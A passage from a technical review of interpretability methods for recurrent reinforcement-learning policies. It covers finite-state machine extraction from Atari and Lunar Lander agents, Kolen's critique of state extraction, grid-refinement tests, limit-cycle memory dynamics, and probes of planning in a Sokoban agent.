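Both teams judge their Atari machines by score, but a machine can match the network's score without choosing the same actions.

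In Koul and colleagues' Bowling results, some of the extracted machines appear to play differently from the original network, even though all four score 60. Each machine has a single observation symbol, but after minimisation two have 33 states and two have 24. A machine with one symbol plays one fixed sequence of actions, and any such sequence has a smallest machine of a definite size. If the minimisation worked properly, the 33-state and 24-state machines must play different sequences, and at most one of those sequences can be what the original network played.

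Counting matching actions is stricter, but a machine with a high count can still fail because of one mismatch, such as the missed fire button. Even perfect agreement on recorded games covers only the situations in those games. To test a machine in other situations, a researcher could force a few random actions, feed the resulting screens to both the network and the machine, and count how often their actions differ from then on. Koul and colleagues trained their bottlenecks on games disturbed in this way, but they do not report how often the finished Atari machines agreed with the networks in such games.

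### Too many decisions to describe

Functional pruning removed every decision point from the Atari machines, but only 11 of 195 from one Lunar Lander machine and 19 of 249 from the other. Both Lunar Lander machines still had more than 1,300 states.

Danesh and colleagues could still explain parts of these machines. Distance to the ground was usually the most salient feature at a decision point. At the first decision point, the machine chooses between the main, left and right engines, and the observations on the three branches differ mainly in horizontal and vertical velocity, which is a sensible basis for steadying the craft. But they concede that the whole machine is difficult to describe concisely.

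Randomised Atari games were more difficult. State sequences from different episodes overlapped a little, but most states occurred in only one episode, so a diagram of such a machine mostly shows each episode as a separate sequence.

Danesh and colleagues offer two explanations. Their method may be inadequate, for example because the quantisation needs improvement. Or the machines may represent the policies accurately, in which case each network stores many nearly open-loop patterns and responds to a new observation by following whichever is nearest.

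Separate states are weak evidence for stored patterns, because a fine-grained code could produce them even for a network that only tracks the ball. An experimenter could test for this by taking two states with nearly identical codes from different episodes, swapping their memories and letting the game continue. If the agent plays on as before, the code has separated memories that the agent treats alike. If the agent does rely on stored patterns, it should continue its current sequence for a while even if the experimenter changes the screen.

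### Trees inside the controller

A policy with few states can still be hard to read. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual drawing of a finite-state controller leaves out most of the policy. Each node contains a table with an action for every observation, and one arrow between nodes may stand for many observations.

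They replace both kinds of table with decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation. In their example, a mouse in a maze senses only which directions are open, so several cells look the same. The controller has two nodes. In the first, the mouse goes up to the top corridor and then left until it reaches a cell it can recognise. The controller then switches to the second node, which takes the mouse to the target. None of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so a reader can see at once that this observation doesn't matter.

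The new controller behaves exactly like the old one and has the same number of nodes. Azeem and colleagues use size as a stand-in for explainability, comparing the number of rows in a table with the number of nodes in a tree. The trees for moving between nodes were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables on one set of test problems and 5.54 times smaller on another. The trees for choosing actions were about 1.7 times smaller on both sets.

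Trees could help with Lunar Lander, where the observations are named quantities such as height and velocity. They would help less with Atari, because a reader can't interpret a question about the 37th unit of a bottleneck code. Trees also don't reduce the number of memory nodes, so a controller with 1,300 nodes would become one with 1,300 sets of trees.

### Policy graphs and a user study

Grouping situations instead of memory codes can also produce a readable diagram. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstracted policy graphs, in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can then see a decision in the context of what the agent is likely to do next.

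*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) makes such graphs more accurate by changing how the agent learns. The agent trains on simplified states, which the method then clusters so that every state in a cluster leads to the same action. The resulting graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those of earlier methods, while the agents' rewards remained competitive. In a user study, the method improved people's accuracy in predicting the agent's behavior by 35.7% on average.

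The method shapes the agent during training, so this result doesn't carry over to machines extracted from an already trained agent. Koul and colleagues, Danesh and colleagues, and Azeem and colleagues report no user studies of their diagrams. The case for these machines as explanations depends on what their makers could read in them, whereas researchers have tested saliency maps on people several times, with mostly disappointing results.

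### Are the states in the network or in the measurement?

In the 1990s, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* objected that dividing a continuous memory into regions can produce a machine that the network doesn't implement. Two memory vectors belong to the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input, and even vectors that are very close together can lead to different outputs.

A system that doubles a number at every step and drops the whole part shows how. Let the output be A below 0.5 and B otherwise:

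| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Output | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |
| Second start | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Output | A | B | A | A | B | B | B |

The two starting points give the same outputs for six readings and then diverge, so a region that contains both cannot be a single state. Halving the size of the regions only delays the problem by one step, because the gap between the points doubles at each step. Kolen shows the same effect in a recurrent network with three memory units. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of a central point stay together at first, fall on both sides of the output boundary by step 17, and are spread widely by step 50.

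Kolen also argues that the same system can yield different machines depending on what the observer measures. For example, a wheel with a dot on it might make a quarter turn between readings. If the observer writes down whether the dot is in the left or right half, the record repeats right, left, left, right, and the smallest machine that produces it has four states. If the observer instead writes down whether the dot is in one particular pair of opposite quarters, the record alternates between yes and no, and two states are enough.

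Kolen's version uses wheels that turn at many different speeds. With two viewing regions, each turn gives a run of r's followed by an almost equally long run of l's. No finite-state machine can match runs of unlimited length, so the records require a more powerful kind of grammar, and with three viewing regions they require an even more powerful one. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, make a similar point about a rock, which never changes state at ordinary scale but passes through countless states at the scale of atoms.

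The Atari machines depend on the measurement. Koul and colleagues extracted two machines from one Boxing agent, with 1,173 and 2,621 states before minimisation, and both scored 100. Their method avoids one symptom that Kolen describes, where the same state and input lead to different next states. But rounding could still make the network behave differently from the original, and the resulting diagram would not show this.

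### Refining the grid

The best reply to Kolen is that some networks have discrete states that the observer did not invent. Casey (1996) proves in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its memory space to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, give a practical test for whether a network is of this kind. They divide the memory space with a grid, extract a machine, and repeat with a finer grid. If the network behaves like a finite-state machine, the size of the extracted machine should settle. If not, it should keep growing. They trained networks with two memory units on the seven Tomita grammars. These are some of the results, where an epoch is one pass through the training strings:

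| Grammar | Epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest known machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every network in the table learned its training strings, but the networks for five of the seven grammars did not behave like finite-state machines when they first learned them. Two of these networks did after more training, while the other three still did not after 10,000 epochs. The change could be sudden. In the network for grammar 4, one epoch moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, yet the extracted machine shrank from as many as 2,564 states to four.

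These results support Kolen's point that fitting a finite-state task doesn't make a network a finite-state machine, but they also show that the test can often distinguish the two, even when the states are hard to see. The memory vectors of the network for grammar 5 looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, yet the fine grid gave a machine with seven states. Blair and Pollack describe the test as strong evidence, not proof.

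A grid of this kind is impossible for a memory of 32 numbers, but the size of the bottleneck can be varied instead. Koul and colleagues' Tracker task passes this version of the test, since three of the four bottleneck settings gave the correct ten states. Danesh and colleagues' machines do not pass as clearly. After minimisation, their two bottleneck settings gave 41 and 19 states for Lunar Lander, and 30 and 11 for Space Invaders. For Atari, even a stable size would prove little, because minimisation can reduce very different agents to one state per action.

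Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even tiny amounts of noise limit a continuous system to what a finite-state machine can do. This guarantees a finite number of states, but there could still be far too many to show in a diagram.

Kolen also concedes that none of this matters if the goal is to obtain a machine and discard the network, as with the LEXPOP controllers.

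### Memory that runs in loops

Kolen's unstable network had weights chosen for demonstration, and trained agents may be much more stable. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in small mazes and in video games with generated levels, including CoinRun, using three types of recurrent network and two training methods. Each agent attempted the same level repeatedly and kept its memory when the level restarted.

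After a few attempts, the agents settled into a repeated route and their hidden states into a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed either an agent's hidden state or its position, the hidden state soon returned to the loop. A loop that attracts nearby paths is called a limit cycle.

To measure the attraction, Li and colleagues ran pairs of almost identical copies of the agent and its environment and tracked the distance $\delta_t$ between them. They averaged

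$$\log\frac{\delta_{t+1}}{\delta_t}$$

over 1,000 steps. If the distance shrinks by 10% per step, the average is about −0.11. In Kolen's doubling example, it is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ until the points are far apart. The trained agents had negative averages and untrained networks had positive ones.

The result from Li and colleagues is partly encouraging for extracting finite-state machines, though they do not extract any themselves. If small differences in memory die out, small enough rounding errors should too. Memory that settles into a loop is also easy to draw as a ring of states. Kolen and Pollack note that a cycle of period two looks like a two-state machine, and longer cycles look like larger machines.

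The ring would not show Li and colleagues' finding that the loop attracts nearby memories, unless the recordings included disturbances. It also would not show how the agent found its route during the first few attempts, a question Li and colleagues leave for future work.

A ring of states also loses the relations between loops. Agents that took similar routes through a maze had loops that lay close together in memory. Li and colleagues compared the arrangement of the routes with the arrangement of the loops and found correlations above 0.7 along all ten dimensions they examined. For a random network made to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after three dimensions. A finite-state machine doesn't record distances between states, so two rings for nearly identical routes look as unrelated as any other two.

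The arrangement also affects behaviour. When the researchers gave an agent the parts of a settled memory that best matched the routes and randomised the rest, it typically reached the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the matching parts removed this advantage.

All these agents repeated the same level many times, which makes repetition in their memory more likely. Li and colleagues expect that agents in tasks without such repeats may settle to a fixed point or behave chaotically. If they behave chaotically, Kolen's objection would apply in full.

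### Memory that holds a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays the game on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The whole board is always visible, so the agent uses its memory to work out what to do rather than to fill in missing information.

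The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read two facts from a square's numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The results, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

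These plans change as the agent computes. It extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later actions better.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then added the probes' own directions to the memory to mark the short way as "never" and to point the agent towards the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level the long way:

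| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the agent's path worked almost every time. Edits to a box's route worked less often, especially in the first layer, but still more often than random edits of similar size. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes find.

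A list of states is a poor way to describe such a memory. With 64 squares and two facts per square, there are $5^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{89}$, possible sets of arrows. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but every plan the agent forms would need its own state, and a new level would usually add more. Two plans that differ by one arrow would be separate circles in the diagram, which wouldn't show that they match on the rest of the board. On a single level, the machine might be a short chain of states that predicts every move correctly but doesn't show that the agent was planning.

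The arrows are readable because they describe the memory in parts. A bottleneck code also has parts, its three-valued units, but an extracted machine treats each complete code as a single symbol. One could instead interpret each unit separately, which Koul and colleagues leave to future work.

It is unclear how far the Sokoban result extends. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. The Atari agents' 32 memory numbers have no layout that matches the screen, so a researcher would not know where to look for a plan. Probes also find only the concepts researchers test for, whereas machine extraction does not require choosing concepts in advance.
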